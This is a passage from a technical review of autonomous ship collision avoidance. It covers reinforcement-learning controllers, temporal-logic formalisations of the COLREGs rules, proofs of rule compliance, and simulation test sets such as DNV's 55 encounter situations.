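The ship also had to give way in every encounter. Meyer and colleagues justified this under Rule 18 by treating the other vessels, which were much larger, as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. That term covers vessels restricted by the work they are doing, so an ordinary large cargo ship does not qualify. Because the ship always had to give way, training gave the policy no incentive to learn the stand-on vessel's duty to keep its course and speed.

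### Risk indices and networks with memory

Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, kept most of this design but replaced the penalty for other vessels with a collision risk index:

CRI = max(0, 0.3 × √(C × T) + 0.2 × B + 0.3 × D + 0.2 × V)

C, T and D rise towards 1 as the CPA, the TCPA and the present distance shrink, respectively. B depends on the bearing. V is the share of the other vessel's velocity that points at the own ship, and it turns negative when the vessel moves away, which favours passing behind. The ship loses 10 × CRI for each vessel in range at every step.

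The preference for starboard turns comes mostly from the bearing term, B. Through B, a vessel 45 degrees off the starboard bow, as in the worked encounter, adds 2 points to the penalty, while the same vessel 45 degrees off the port bow adds 0.9. The ship can therefore lower its penalty by turning right until the other vessel lies to its left. Larsen and colleagues started with weights from earlier literature, which emphasised CPA and TCPA, and had to raise the other weights until the ship behaved as they wanted.

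After about 4,000 episodes, the collision rate was close to zero. In tests with one other vessel, the ship behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three situations: head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. The other vessel's starting angles were always within 5 degrees of the standard values for that situation, so the tests provide little evidence about unusual geometries. The study covers only Rules 14 to 16, so the runs with a vessel crossing from port did not test Rule 17.

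Both controllers received data on only the nearest moving vessel in each sector. Waltz and Okhrin instead gave theirs the course, speed and position of every ship, as AIS would supply them. They note that some earlier designs considered only the most dangerous ship or trained a separate policy for each number of ships. Their network is recurrent, meaning it processes its inputs in sequence. It reads the ships one after another, in order of rising risk, so it can handle any number. It also reads the two previous observations alongside the current one, which helps when data are late or noisy.

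Every three seconds, Waltz and Okhrin's controller can move the rudder of a simulated tanker five degrees either way or leave it where it is. They trained it for ten million steps, almost a year of simulated time. Episodes continued after a collision, so the program gathered more examples of the low scores that collisions receive.

Their reward has an explicit rule term. It deducts 0.325 at every step in which the tanker's bow swings to port, if the meeting is head-on or the other vessel is crossing from starboard and the CPA still lies ahead. This is closer to the wording of the rules than a bearing penalty, but it leaves gaps:

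- A give-way ship that holds its course loses nothing under the rule term.
- If the own ship in the worked encounter takes two minutes to swing 30 degrees to port, it loses 13 points. It can then hold the new course across the other vessel's bow without any further deduction from this term.
- A separate risk term is meant to discourage crossing ahead, but in the worked encounter its surcharge begins only with turns of more than 30 degrees.
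- The risk term does little to make early action attractive. On a collision course it deducts 0.25 per step five minutes before the collision and 0.28 two minutes before.

In Waltz and Okhrin's tests, the trained policy did not exploit these gaps. The tests covered 24 encounters with a single ship and the Imazu problems, a standard set that includes 18 encounters with several ships. The tanker reached its goal every time without a collision, turned right for head-on vessels and for those crossing from starboard, and did not cross close ahead of another ship. A planner using Kuwata and colleagues' velocity obstacles also generally found short, safe paths, but sometimes crossed another ship's bow.

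### From simulator to sea

Two systems published in 2026 use rewards with no term for following the rules. Their designers reward progress and penalise collisions, then check or correct the learned command before the ship carries it out. One such method is action masking, which lets the policy choose only among actions already checked as allowed. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) applies it to the collision regulations.

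In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real 17-ton vessel without further training. They describe this as the first successful trial of its kind at that size. Their simulator can simulate 65,536 vessels at once on a graphics processor. The policy receives a map-like picture of its surroundings and a sequence of past observations, and once a second it picks one of 18 headings.

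A simulator never matches the sea exactly, so Cui and colleagues varied the simulated conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. In each episode they randomly chose the current's direction and strength and added small errors to the sensor readings and steering commands. In sea trials, a policy trained without this variation steered in rapid zigzags. A policy without the memory of past observations could not cope with the vessel's inertia and ran into obstacles. The full version reached its destination smoothly.

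The vessel ran at 10 knots with an operator on board who could take over at any time. The coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only on the simulator's map, and real traffic was included only when AIS detected it. The trials are therefore good evidence that a learned policy can handle a real vessel's dynamics, but weaker evidence about encounters with other vessels. Cui and colleagues did not measure compliance with the rules. Their action mask blocks headings that lead to an early collision but treats port and starboard alike, so nothing in the system favours the starboard turn that Rule 14 requires.

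Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, worked on the sensor data. Their simulated boat tracks other vessels with a Kalman filter, which also estimates the size of its own errors. That estimate can be badly wrong, and a policy trained on such data learns from situations that never existed. Zhang and colleagues compare the filter's stated error with the error that recent measurements imply, and calculate

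trust = 1 / (1 + difference)

A training example with a difference of 4 gets a trust of 0.2, so it has a fifth of the usual influence on the network that estimates future reward.

They tested the policy with three to six other vessels. For three seconds in each run, the position data were two seconds old and the noise was ten times its normal size. The policy reached its goal in 91.4 per cent of runs, against 79.7 per cent for ordinary PPO. A version that estimated its own uncertainty but ignored trust reached 86.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from 91.4. Over five training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the success rate of ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of almost 12 percentage points.

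A model predictive controller that included the rules succeeded in only 34 per cent of the same scenarios. It took about 300 milliseconds per decision, while the simulation advanced in steps of 100 milliseconds. The learned policy took about one millisecond.

The complete system applies the rules after training, using a separate program that adds a starboard correction to the policy's steering command when another vessel is ahead or to starboard and will pass close. This correction covers only Rules 14 and 15. It grows smoothly with the danger, so the boat doesn't jerk when a vessel moves from one bearing sector to the next. Another calculation then changes the command as little as needed to satisfy a set of safety constraints. The system succeeded in 82 per cent of runs with ten other vessels, more than the policy had met in training.

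### How the other vessels behaved in training

In all five studies, the other vessels in training ignored the ship that was learning.

| Study | Other vessels in training | Other vessels in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Straight lines | Recorded AIS tracks |
| Larsen and colleagues | Straight lines | Recorded AIS tracks |
| Waltz and Okhrin | None to three, on straight lines | Up to seven copies of the same policy |
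| Cui and colleagues | Three, at constant speed round fixed loops | Real vessels reported by AIS |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three to six, on straight lines | Up to ten, on straight lines |

Starting this way makes sense. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study sensor errors separately from changes in the other vessels' motion. Recorded tracks are more realistic because they include the turns that real crews made. But those crews were reacting to the ships present at the time, and their tracks do not change when the learning ship turns.

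The traffic in Zhang and colleagues' simulator departs from the rules, so the ship with the right of way has to do all the avoiding. In one test scenario, a vessel approached the own ship from the port quarter, about 124 degrees off the bow. Under Rule 13 it was overtaking and had to keep clear, but it kept straight on. Without the safety calculation, the policy let it come too close within four seconds. With the calculation, the own ship slowed and turned to starboard, and the vessels passed safely.

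### Meeting a vessel unlike the training traffic

None of these studies tested a policy against vessels running unfamiliar software, so the problems to expect can only be inferred from the training set-up. The clearest one concerns the stand-on vessel, which Rule 17 requires to keep its course and speed. If the give-way vessel never gives way in training, keeping course and speed always ends in a collision or a late escape. The training therefore penalises following the rule, and the policy learns to act early.

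Meyer and colleagues' policy passes behind vessels that cross from port. Suppose the westbound vessel in the worked encounter follows such a policy and turns 30 degrees to port to pass behind the northbound ship. This is safe against the training traffic. But a northbound ship that obeys Rule 15 may turn 30 degrees to starboard at the same moment, and the ships would then collide, as in the earlier table of nine combinations. The policy receives new observations every few seconds and may still avoid the collision, but it was never trained with a vessel that turns.

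Memory does not solve this by itself. A recurrent network can in principle detect the start of another vessel's turn from successive observations. In straight-line traffic, however, only the ship's own manoeuvres change the CPA calculated at the outset, so training does not reward the network for detecting turns.

Waltz and Okhrin's last test, by contrast, shows that learned behaviour can carry over to vessels that manoeuvre. They placed four and then eight ships in a ring, all heading for the centre and steered by the same policy. Every ship turned right and then left, and none collided, although the policy had trained with no more than three other ships, all moving in straight lines. The arrangement was favourable, though, because every ship had the same view and ran the same policy, so they all turned the same way.

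Training several ships together would give the policy practice with vessels that react. Cui and colleagues, whose simulator can run several learning ships at once, plan to do this. But if all the ships are copies of one policy, they can learn behaviour that works only with other copies. In the worked encounter, the CPA is 2,120 m whether both ships turn to port or both turn to starboard, so a reward based on distance alone does not favour either direction. Adding a rule term to the reward can settle the direction, but the copies will also share a timing and size of turn, which the rules leave open. An unfamiliar vessel designed differently may act earlier or later, or slow down instead of turning.

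A more promising approach is to vary the traffic as Cui and colleagues varied the current. Some vessels would give way early, some late and some never, and some would follow other planners or deliberately create difficult situations. The proportions the designer chooses can determine whether the policy obeys Rule 17. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 50 for an early detour, and the stand-on vessel must choose at the outset between detouring and holding its course throughout. Holding course scores better on average only if fewer than one give-way vessel in 200 fails to act. If the failure rate in the simulator is higher, the policy learns to break the rule. If the ship could wait and still turn in time, as Rule 17 allows, waiting would still score better at higher failure rates.

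## Can compliance with the rules be proved?

A proof of compliance covers every encounter that meets its assumptions, whereas testing a learned policy covers only the simulated encounters. But a proof needs the rules as exact statements and holds only for those statements. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), by Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, is the most complete attempt at such a proof for the collision regulations. They prove that a ship steered by reinforcement learning always obeys a set of formulas based on Rules 13 to 17. They do not prove that it never collides, and the formulas differ from the rules in ways that matter when the other vessel is unfamiliar.

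### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. It starts from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the other vessel is on the starboard side". Three operators extend them over time:

- G(p), "always": p is true at every future step.
- F(p), "eventually": p is true at one future step or more.
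- p U q, "until": p stays true at every step until q becomes true.

A subscript limits an operator to a time window, so F[0,130](p) means that p becomes true at some moment in the next 130 seconds. The signs ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". "If p then q" counts as true whenever p is false, so a ship that never meets another vessel counts as obeying every rule about encounters.

In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), Krasowski and Althoff wrote the steering rules for two power-driven vessels in this language. They believed they were the first to do so, although *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules*, by Kreutzmann, Wolter and colleagues, had already proposed a rule language based on a related logic of space and time. The constants below come from the 2024 paper, which revises the 2021 formulas.

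### The crossing rule as a formula

Rule 15 applies to a crossing, so the formula needs a definition of one. The own ship is the give-way vessel in a crossing if three predicates are true together:

- *Collision possible.* The own ship's velocity lies inside the velocity obstacle, and at the present closing speed the vessels would meet within 420 seconds. The obstacle is wide enough to demand at least two lengths of the other vessel as clearance.
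- *Right sector.* The other vessel lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of the own ship's bow.
- *Heading left.* The other vessel's heading points between 5 and 175 degrees to the left of the own ship's heading.

The duty should begin once, at the start of the crossing, and a momentary false reading should not trigger it. The formula therefore uses a further predicate:

persistent_crossing = ¬crossing ∧ G[10,60](crossing)

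This says that there is no crossing now, but there will be one at every step from 10 to 60 seconds ahead. The software can check this in advance because it predicts both vessels on a constant course and speed. The 60 seconds are the reaction time, meaning the time an officer would need to decide whether the situation will last. The whole rule is then

G( persistent_crossing ⇒ F[0,130](starboard_turn) ∧ F[60,200](¬collision_possible) )

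Whenever a lasting crossing begins, the ship must turn visibly to starboard within 130 seconds, and at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the start it must no longer be on a collision course. The predicate starboard_turn is true once the ship has turned at least 20 degrees to starboard since the crossing began. The 130 seconds are the 60-second reaction time plus 70 seconds for the manoeuvre, and the 200 seconds allow another 70.

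In the worked encounter, if both ships had been on the same courses earlier, the formula would have started 420 seconds before the collision, with the ships 5,940 m (3.2 nm) apart. The northbound ship would have to complete its 20-degree turn at least 290 seconds before the collision and be off the collision course at least 220 seconds before it. If it turned by exactly 20 degrees at the end of the reaction time, it would pass at about 880 m. That distance is enough for a 175-metre vessel but too little for a 400-metre one, so the required turn can be larger than the minimum.

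The formulas for head-on meetings and overtaking follow the same pattern, except that an overtaking vessel may turn either way. The stand-on rule uses "until":

G( keep ⇒ (no_turning U ¬keep) )

Here `keep` is true while the own ship is the stand-on vessel, and `no_turning` is true while its heading has changed by less than 10 degrees.

### Where the formulas and the rules differ

The formulas are stricter than the convention in some places and looser in others. A give-way ship that slows down enough to pass clear, as Rule 8 allows, breaks the crossing formula because it has not turned. The stand-on formula is looser because it limits only heading, while Rule 17 also covers speed. For the safe speed of Rule 6, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) require only that the ship's speed stay between zero and its maximum, a range the simulated ship cannot leave.

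One difference leaves a dangerous case uncovered. The formulas treat a meeting as head-on if the other vessel lies within 5 degrees of the own ship's bow and its heading is within 5 degrees of directly opposite. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, each 4 degrees off the other's bow. Their headings are then 8 degrees from opposite, so the meeting is not head-on. The other vessel is less than 5 degrees to the side, so it is not a crossing either. No give-way or stand-on formula applies, so each ship satisfies all of them whatever it does. An officer would turn to starboard, because Rule 14 requires a vessel in doubt to assume a head-on situation. Widening one of the definitions would easily fix this, but the proof did not reveal the gap because Krasowski and Althoff show only that at most one kind of encounter can apply at a time. Safety would also require at least one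 to apply.

Krasowski and Althoff (2021) tested the first version of their formulas on AIS records from January 2019 for about 1,300 vessels in three areas off the US coast. They found that 98 per cent of the vessels obeyed all the formulas. This shows that the formulas don't classify ordinary seafaring as unlawful. It shows much less about how crews handle collision risks, because a vessel also counted as obeying a rule that never applied to it.

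### Ranking the rules

In 2021 the pair left out the last-minute manoeuvre of a stand-on vessel because the convention describes it too loosely. The 2024 paper adds an emergency rule for it and ranks the formulas, with the emergency rule first, the three give-way rules equal second, and the stand-on rule last. A stand-on ship therefore becomes a give-way ship if the other vessel changes course so that a give-way rule applies.

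A statechart, a diagram of modes with conditions for moving between them, implements this ranking. It has six modes: no conflict, stand-on, crossing, head-on, overtaking and emergency. The ship starts in "no conflict" and enters one of the four encounter modes when the matching predicate becomes true. It stays in a give-way mode until a collision is no longer possible, even if the bearing to the other vessel changes. It switches from any mode to "emergency" if the emergency test is met.

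The memory is shorter than Rule 13 requires, because the statechart returns to "no conflict" as soon as the ships are no longer on a collision course. Suppose the own ship is overtaking another vessel, has drawn level on its starboard side, and then turns left across its bow. A collision becomes possible again, and because the other vessel is now on the own ship's port side, the statechart makes the own ship the stand-on vessel. Under Rule 13, the own ship must still keep clear.

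### Detecting an emergency

The emergency test uses set-based prediction, which computes every position that the other vessel could reach within a given time. The software treats the other vessel as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 m/s² and never exceeds 10 m/s. After t seconds, such a vessel can be at most ½ × 0.045 × t² metres from where a steady course would have taken it:

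| Time ahead | Largest possible distance from the predicted position |
|---|---|
| 60 s | 81 m |
| 120 s | 324 m |
| 180 s | 729 m |

The program enlarges this area to allow for the vessel's length and width at every possible heading. It then checks whether the own ship, holding its course and speed, would touch the area within the next 180 seconds. If so, the situation counts as an emergency.

The prediction holds only if the other vessel stays within the two assumed limits. At 10 m/s, an acceleration of 0.045 m/s² lets a vessel turn by about 15 degrees a minute. The simulated own ship, a 175-metre container vessel, may turn at up to 1.7 degrees per second in an emergency, and another vessel that handled like it could leave the predicted area within seconds. Krasowski and Althoff say that the limits must be wide enough to cover what real vessels do. For an unfamiliar vessel, someone must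 choose the limits without knowing how it handles, and wider limits make the alarm go off earlier and more often.

In an emergency, a fixed controller takes over. If the other vessel is ahead and coming roughly towards the own ship, the own ship turns 90 degrees to port or starboard, depending on the geometry. If the other vessel is nearly astern and a minute of gentle acceleration would certainly resolve the danger, the own ship speeds up. In all other cases, it steers for a point behind the other vessel's stern. The emergency ends when the other vessel is behind the own ship, moving away, and more than 350 m (two own-ship lengths) from it.

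### The missing stage of Rule 17

The statechart leaves out the stage of Rule 17 in which the stand-on vessel may act but need not. A stand-on ship keeps its exact course and speed until the emergency test is triggered, and until then nothing checks whether the other vessel is giving way as required. The test depends only on what that vessel could physically do, so it can be triggered even if the vessel has already turned and will pass at 500 m.

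In the worked encounter, the westbound stand-on vessel would hold its course and speed until about three minutes before the collision. (The northbound ship already sails at the 10 m/s limit. With a limit of 20 m/s, the alarm would come about 50 seconds earlier.) The controller would then turn to port to steer for the northbound ship's stern. At that point the northbound ship could still avoid the collision alone, because a 30-degree starboard turn would take it past at 660 m. Rule 17 therefore still normally bans the westbound vessel's port turn, which could cancel a late starboard turn by the northbound ship.

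### Finding a lawful manoeuvre

A give-way ship has more freedom, so the software searches for manoeuvres that satisfy the formula. It divides time into 40-second segments, during which turning rate and acceleration stay constant. A manoeuvre has to begin with a segment that turns the ship at least 20 degrees in the required direction. Two of the three turning rates on each side are fast enough, turning the ship about 27 and 41 degrees in one segment.

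The program then simulates the segment and accepts the manoeuvre if it passes two checks:

- during the manoeuvre, the own ship never touches the area around the other vessel, which the program enlarges for safety;
- at the end, no collision is possible on the new courses.

If the manoeuvre fails, the program adds a second segment, in which the ship either repeats the turn or sails straight at a constant or rising speed. Once the ship sails straight, it keeps the same acceleration to the end. The search stops at the first length that produces an acceptable manoeuvre, or after 200 seconds.

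These restrictions keep the search small. The ship can choose among seven turning rates and seven accelerations in each segment, so without them there would be 49⁵, or about 282 million, sequences of five segments. With the restrictions, each opening turn leads to only 17 sequences of that length.

For both checks, the program assumes that the other vessel holds its course and speed. Rule 17 requires this in a crossing or an overtaking. In a head-on meeting, the other vessel should also turn to starboard, so the assumption makes the own ship turn further than necessary.

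Action masking limits the learned policy to the actions that the current mode allows. When there is no conflict, the policy may choose any action. In a give-way mode, it chooses among the accepted manoeuvres. In the stand-on and emergency modes, only one action is allowed, so the network has no influence on how the ship behaves.

### What happened in the test

Krasowski and Althoff (2024) generated 2,000 critical encounters and used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. In each encounter, two ships started at 3 to 7 m/s, 2,000 to 3,500 m from their closest point of approach, and the other vessel kept an almost constant course and speed. They trained each kind of agent ten times, using a different random seed and three million steps each time. They also tested the agents on 49 encounters from the AIS records, in which the own ship replaced one of the recorded vessels.

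| Agent | Generated: reached goal | Generated: collided | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule reward, no masking | 86.8% | 3.13% | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Rule reward, no masking | 90.7% | 2.85% | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Rule reward, masking added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
| Masking in training and testing | 86.3% | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

The masked agents never broke a formula. The agents with only a rule reward broke them about twice per run on average, counting each time step in which a stand-on ship wrongly turned as a separate violation. Masking reduced the share of goals reached by only about four percentage points when the agent had trained with it.

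Adding the mask only after training halved the success rate on the generated encounters. Krasowski and Althoff suspect that the mask pushed these agents into situations they had seldom or never met in training. A designer who plans to verify a learned controller should therefore include the verification in training. On the recorded encounters, which were less critical, adding the mask late lowered the success rate only slightly, and the differences in success between the three kinds of masked agent were not statistically significant.

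The comparison probably overstates the advantage of masking somewhat. The rule reward used Meyer and colleagues' penalty formula with its original constants, which suit vessels approaching at walking pace. A reward tuned for ships at 3 to 7 m/s might have brought the collision rate below 2.85 per cent, though there is no reason to expect zero.

### What is proved and what was observed

The proof has three steps. At most one kind of encounter can apply at a time, the statechart satisfies the ranked formulas, and an agent limited to the actions the current mode allows also satisfies them. The result holds for every trajectory that meets the assumptions, including those during training.

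The absence of collisions was observed in about 6,000 generated test runs and 490 recorded ones, not proved. It depends partly on the emergency controller, which Krasowski and Althoff could not verify because the convention doesn't define what minimising the risk means. The other vessel never gave way in the generated encounters, so the controller's port turn was never tested against a late starboard turn by that vessel.

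The proof assumes two power-driven vessels on the open sea, with no shoals, channels or traffic lanes, which excludes much of real navigation. It also assumes that the own ship moves exactly as a simple model predicts and measures the other vessel without error. Each encounter must begin before any rule applies, so the proof does not cover a ship that first detects the other vessel 300 seconds before the collision, as in the worked encounter. The limit to two vessels comes from the convention itself, because duties to several vessels can contradict each other, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates.

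The formulas must also leave the ship at least one lawful action. If the crossing formula starts too late, the emergency test may be triggered during a correct give-way manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the constants by hand to prevent this, and suggest that a theorem prover, a program that derives or checks each step of a proof, could guarantee that it doesn't happen. They leave that to future work because position and speed vary continuously. Their own proofs are short and done by hand, and a machine-checked version might have exposed the uncovered case between head-on and crossing.

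With an unfamiliar vessel, the weakest assumption is that the other ship holds its course while the own ship gives way. If the other ship turns to port instead, a manoeuvre that passed both checks can take the own ship straight towards it. The own ship would still satisfy the formulas, but it would depend on the unverified emergency controller to avoid a collision. Krasowski and Althoff call the property they prove legal safety, meaning that the ship does not cause a collision by breaking the rules. That is valuable to an owner or a court, but a crew also needs to know that the ships will not collide.

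### Checking every move in a simplified sea

Researchers using timed automata take the opposite approach and simplify the world until a computer can examine all of it. A timed automaton is a diagram of states with clocks that determine when the system may or must move from one state to another. *Formal Verification of COLREG-Based Navigation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén, 2020) models a crossing as a game between the give-way ship and an environment that includes the stand-on ship, which usually holds its course but can deviate. The tool UPPAAL Stratego found a strategy that keeps the ships at least a set distance apart in this model, whatever the environment does.

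Within the model, this result is stronger than the Munich proof because it rules out collisions themselves. But the model is much coarser, with only two ships, whole-number speeds from 0 to 10 and a few waypoints. It also leaves out sensor error, on the grounds that modern ships carry redundant equipment. The phrase "whatever the environment does" covers only the moves that the designers gave the stand-on ship.

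The tool also looked for the cheapest safe strategy, and the give-way ship was more likely to change course than speed. This result follows from the fuel costs the designers assigned, and the tool found it by statistical sampling, using 62 simulated runs for calm weather and 582 for wind. Readers of such papers need to check which results come from exhaustive search and which from sampling. *Formal Development of Multi-vessel Navigation*, a later paper by the same group, extends the game to several ships. Others have used timed automata to check hazard analyses, as in *Towards Hazard Analysis Result Verification for Autonomous Ships*.

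Formal methods can also be used to look for faults in the rules themselves. In *Constraint Programming-Based Verification of COLREG Safety*, Vain, Tsiopoulos and colleagues (2025) expressed part of the convention as logical constraints and had a computer search for situations that satisfy them and still go wrong. They found cases in which two vessels in symmetrical positions make the same decision and then deadlock, keep adjusting to each other endlessly, or come dangerously close, though neither directly contradicts the rules. Ships running identical software have this weakness in mirror-image encounters, and a proof that one ship complies with the rules cannot detect it.

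### Allowing for waves and measurement limits

Two projects from 2026 relax assumptions that the Munich proof makes. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) deal with uncertain motion in *Staying on Spec*. They ran about 100 trials with a model ship in a laboratory pool, measured how far waves and other disturbances moved it from its predicted path, and fed the range of disturbances into a simulator. They used 1,500 simulated trajectories to build a region around each predicted position and another 1,500 to check it. The result is probabilistic. With near certainty, at least 95.5 per cent of trajectories generated in the same way stay inside the region for the next 2.5 seconds.

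The monitor then evaluates the crossing and head-on formulas over the whole region. It computes their robustness, the amount by which a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, which testers also use as a score. Because the other vessel could be anywhere in the region, the result is an interval from the lowest to the highest possible value. The own ship turns to starboard as soon as the highest value is positive, which means that an encounter is possible.

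Dietrich and colleagues compared the interval monitor with two simpler ones, using a one-metre tug as the own ship and a 2.6-metre drillship as the other vessel. Each monitor was tested in 40 encounters, half of them in waves. There were no collisions with the interval monitor, five with a monitor that used only the centre of each region, and one with a monitor based on the time to the closest point of approach. The difference between zero and one in 40 could be chance. The comparison with the centre-only monitor is more convincing, because that monitor detected head-on meetings about three seconds later and missed some altogether.

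The guarantee depends on the other vessel behaving as it did when the researchers collected their samples. They drew its thruster commands at random, both in the simulator and in the pool. An unfamiliar vessel's commands are not random, and holding the rudder hard over may be rare among random samples but common in an emergency. Even the waves differed a little, and in two of 60 trials the disturbance fell outside the assumed range. The team also took measurements with a motion-capture system, which no ship has at sea.

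The same formulas can guide training, though this does not prove compliance. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, search for encounters in which the current policy breaks a formula and then train it on them. The policy then complies more consistently in encounters with another vessel that reacts and obeys the rules itself.

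### A guarantee that does not depend on the other ship's software

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, make no assumption about how the other vessel decides. A control barrier function is a number that stays positive while the ship is safe. Theirs is

h = d² − r²

where d is the distance to the other vessel and r a chosen safety radius. In its simplest form, the method requires that

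rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

with k a positive constant. The ships may close quickly while they are far apart, but the permitted closing speed shrinks to zero as the distance approaches r. If the condition always holds, the distance never falls below r.

The rate of change depends on both ships, but the own ship controls only itself, so it assumes that the other vessel will always make the worst move available. A filter changes the planner's command as little as possible to satisfy the condition. Each nearby vessel adds one condition.

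The guarantee needs three things:

- the own ship knows the other vessel's position and heading;
- it knows the other vessel's maximum speed and turning rate, or an upper limit on them;
- it can move at least as fast as the other vessel in any direction.

Small harbour craft may satisfy the last condition among themselves, but a loaded tanker that meets a fast ferry does not. The model also lets a ship change its velocity instantly, because Paine and colleagues assume they cannot know how another vessel responds to its controls. And the conditions can conflict. If two vessels close in from opposite sides, there may be no command that moves the own ship away from both.

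The filter contains no collision regulations, and in the worked encounter its actions conflict with them. The northbound ship initially approaches the other vessel at 7.1 m/s along the line between them. A 30-degree turn to starboard, which Rule 15 calls for, first raises this speed to 9.7 m/s and only later increases the distance, whereas a 30-degree turn to port immediately lowers the speed to 2.6 m/s. When the filter intervenes, it therefore slows the ship and turns it to port, towards the other vessel's bow. If both ships used only this filter, their tracks would stay mirror images. With a chosen radius of 1,000 m, the filter would keep them that far apart, and neither would ever get past the other.

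Paine and colleagues therefore combined the filter with the rule-following behaviours of interval programming. They compared the combination with each method alone in simulation, and ran trials on the water with three different crewless boats and one boat under human control. The combination was the safest and most efficient. The rule-following behaviours select a manoeuvre that the other crew can expect, and the filter intervenes only if the distance between the vessels shrinks too fast. The designer still has to set the radius small enough that the filter does not interfere with an ordinary lawful pass.

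## How is a collision-avoidance system tested in simulation?

In simulation, a tester can run the whole system, including the parts that a proof leaves out, and can stage near-collisions without endangering a crew. Trials at sea are slow, expensive, and hard to repeat exactly after a software update. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, argues in *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* that real-life testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

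Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) describe DNV's proposed test set-up in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*. A program called the test manager starts an encounter in a simulator. The software under test steers the own ship, while the same or different software steers the other vessels. A second program, the evaluator, scores the recorded tracks. Pedersen and colleagues expect sea trials and the first years of service to reveal the common failures. Failures that occur only in rare situations could go undetected for decades, and simulation is meant to find them sooner.

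### Fixed sets of encounters

The oldest set of test situations still in wide use is the 22 that Imazu proposed in 1987, each with one, two or three other ships. Pedersen and colleagues criticize the set because every ship has a fixed position, course and speed, although a small change in any of these can completely alter what the software does. They also object that in the situations with several ships, all of them would reach the same point at the same moment, which is unlikely at sea.

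DNV's own set has 55 situations, chosen after a study of past traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. For the own ship, an encounter with one other vessel can be of five types: head-on, crossing as the give-way vessel, crossing as the stand-on vessel, overtaking, and being overtaken. Five situations each cover a different single type, another 15 cover every possible pair, and the remaining 35 match the number of possible groups of three. In situation 12, for example, one vessel lies 45 degrees off the starboard bow and would hit the own ship after 19 minutes, while another approaches from the port side and would hit it after 16. The own ship must give way to the first and hold its course for the second.

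The set is meant for quick "pre-screening". If the software fails any situation, its developers must correct it and run the set again. This is a sensible first test, but the set is public and fixed, so after a few rounds developers may have tuned the software to these 55 situations.

Pedersen and colleagues list the bearings for the 20 test situations with one or two other vessels, and no vessel starts within 7 degrees of the own ship's overtaking line. Software that misplaces that line by a degree or two, and so holds its course when it should give way, would pass all 20.

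The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN has been working towards a shared test for several years. In *New Joint Industry Project for Collision Avoided Testbed* (2020), it invited classification societies, developers and ship operators to help develop a standard method. According to MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), it then spent a year and a half building a proof of concept for Singapore's defence technology agency and the Dutch defence organisation COMMIT. The scenarios came from the judgement of experienced seafarers and from AIS records of two sea areas.

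In October 2026, MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reported that MARIN had run a commercial navigation system through the 55 DNV situations. Further runs included dense traffic taken from AIS, fishing vessels, waters close to shore and randomly generated encounters. The article reflects the account of Robosys, which makes the system. It says that MARIN obtained performance scores but gives none of them, and it does not say whether the system failed any situation. The headline says that Robosys "validates" the software, but the text says that the testbed will be able to validate such systems "once mature". The campaign therefore shows that an independent institute can run the DNV situations on a commercial product, but not how well the product did.

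Other test sets cover conditions that DNV's leaves out. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, proposes the AMC Test, with 80 simulator scenarios that include restricted visibility and coastal waters. Krasowski and Althoff publish CommonOcean, in which each benchmark combines a scenario, a model of the vessel and a cost function. Fixing all three lets research groups compare their planners under the same conditions.

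### Recorded and generated encounters

Testers can also extract encounters from AIS records, usually by searching for places and times where ships came close, and replace one of those ships with the own ship. The traffic is then realistic, except that it omits small craft that do not broadcast. However, dangerous encounters are rare in the records. Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025), in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, instead rebuild encounters that ended in real collisions, including some in which the rules cannot be strictly applied.

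A generator can produce as many encounters as the tester wants. In DNV's, the user chooses the type of encounter and the own ship's course and speed. The program then works backwards:

1. It picks a time between 10 and 20 minutes ahead and calculates where the own ship will be.
2. It places the other vessel somewhere inside a circle around that point.
3. It picks a bearing and a speed that suit the type of encounter, and calculates where the other vessel must start.
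4. It checks that the result really is the requested type and that the other vessel's path doesn't cross land. If either check fails, it tries again.

If the circle has zero radius, the ships are on an exact collision course, as they are throughout the fixed set. A wider circle also produces near misses, in which the software has to determine whether there is a risk of collision.

Simulating every possible encounter is impractical. One other vessel can differ in bearing, distance, course and speed, and the own ship's speed can vary too. Twenty values for each of these five quantities give 3.2 million encounters. A second vessel adds four more quantities and raises the number to 512 billion, which would take about 16 years at a thousand simulations a second.

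### Scoring a run

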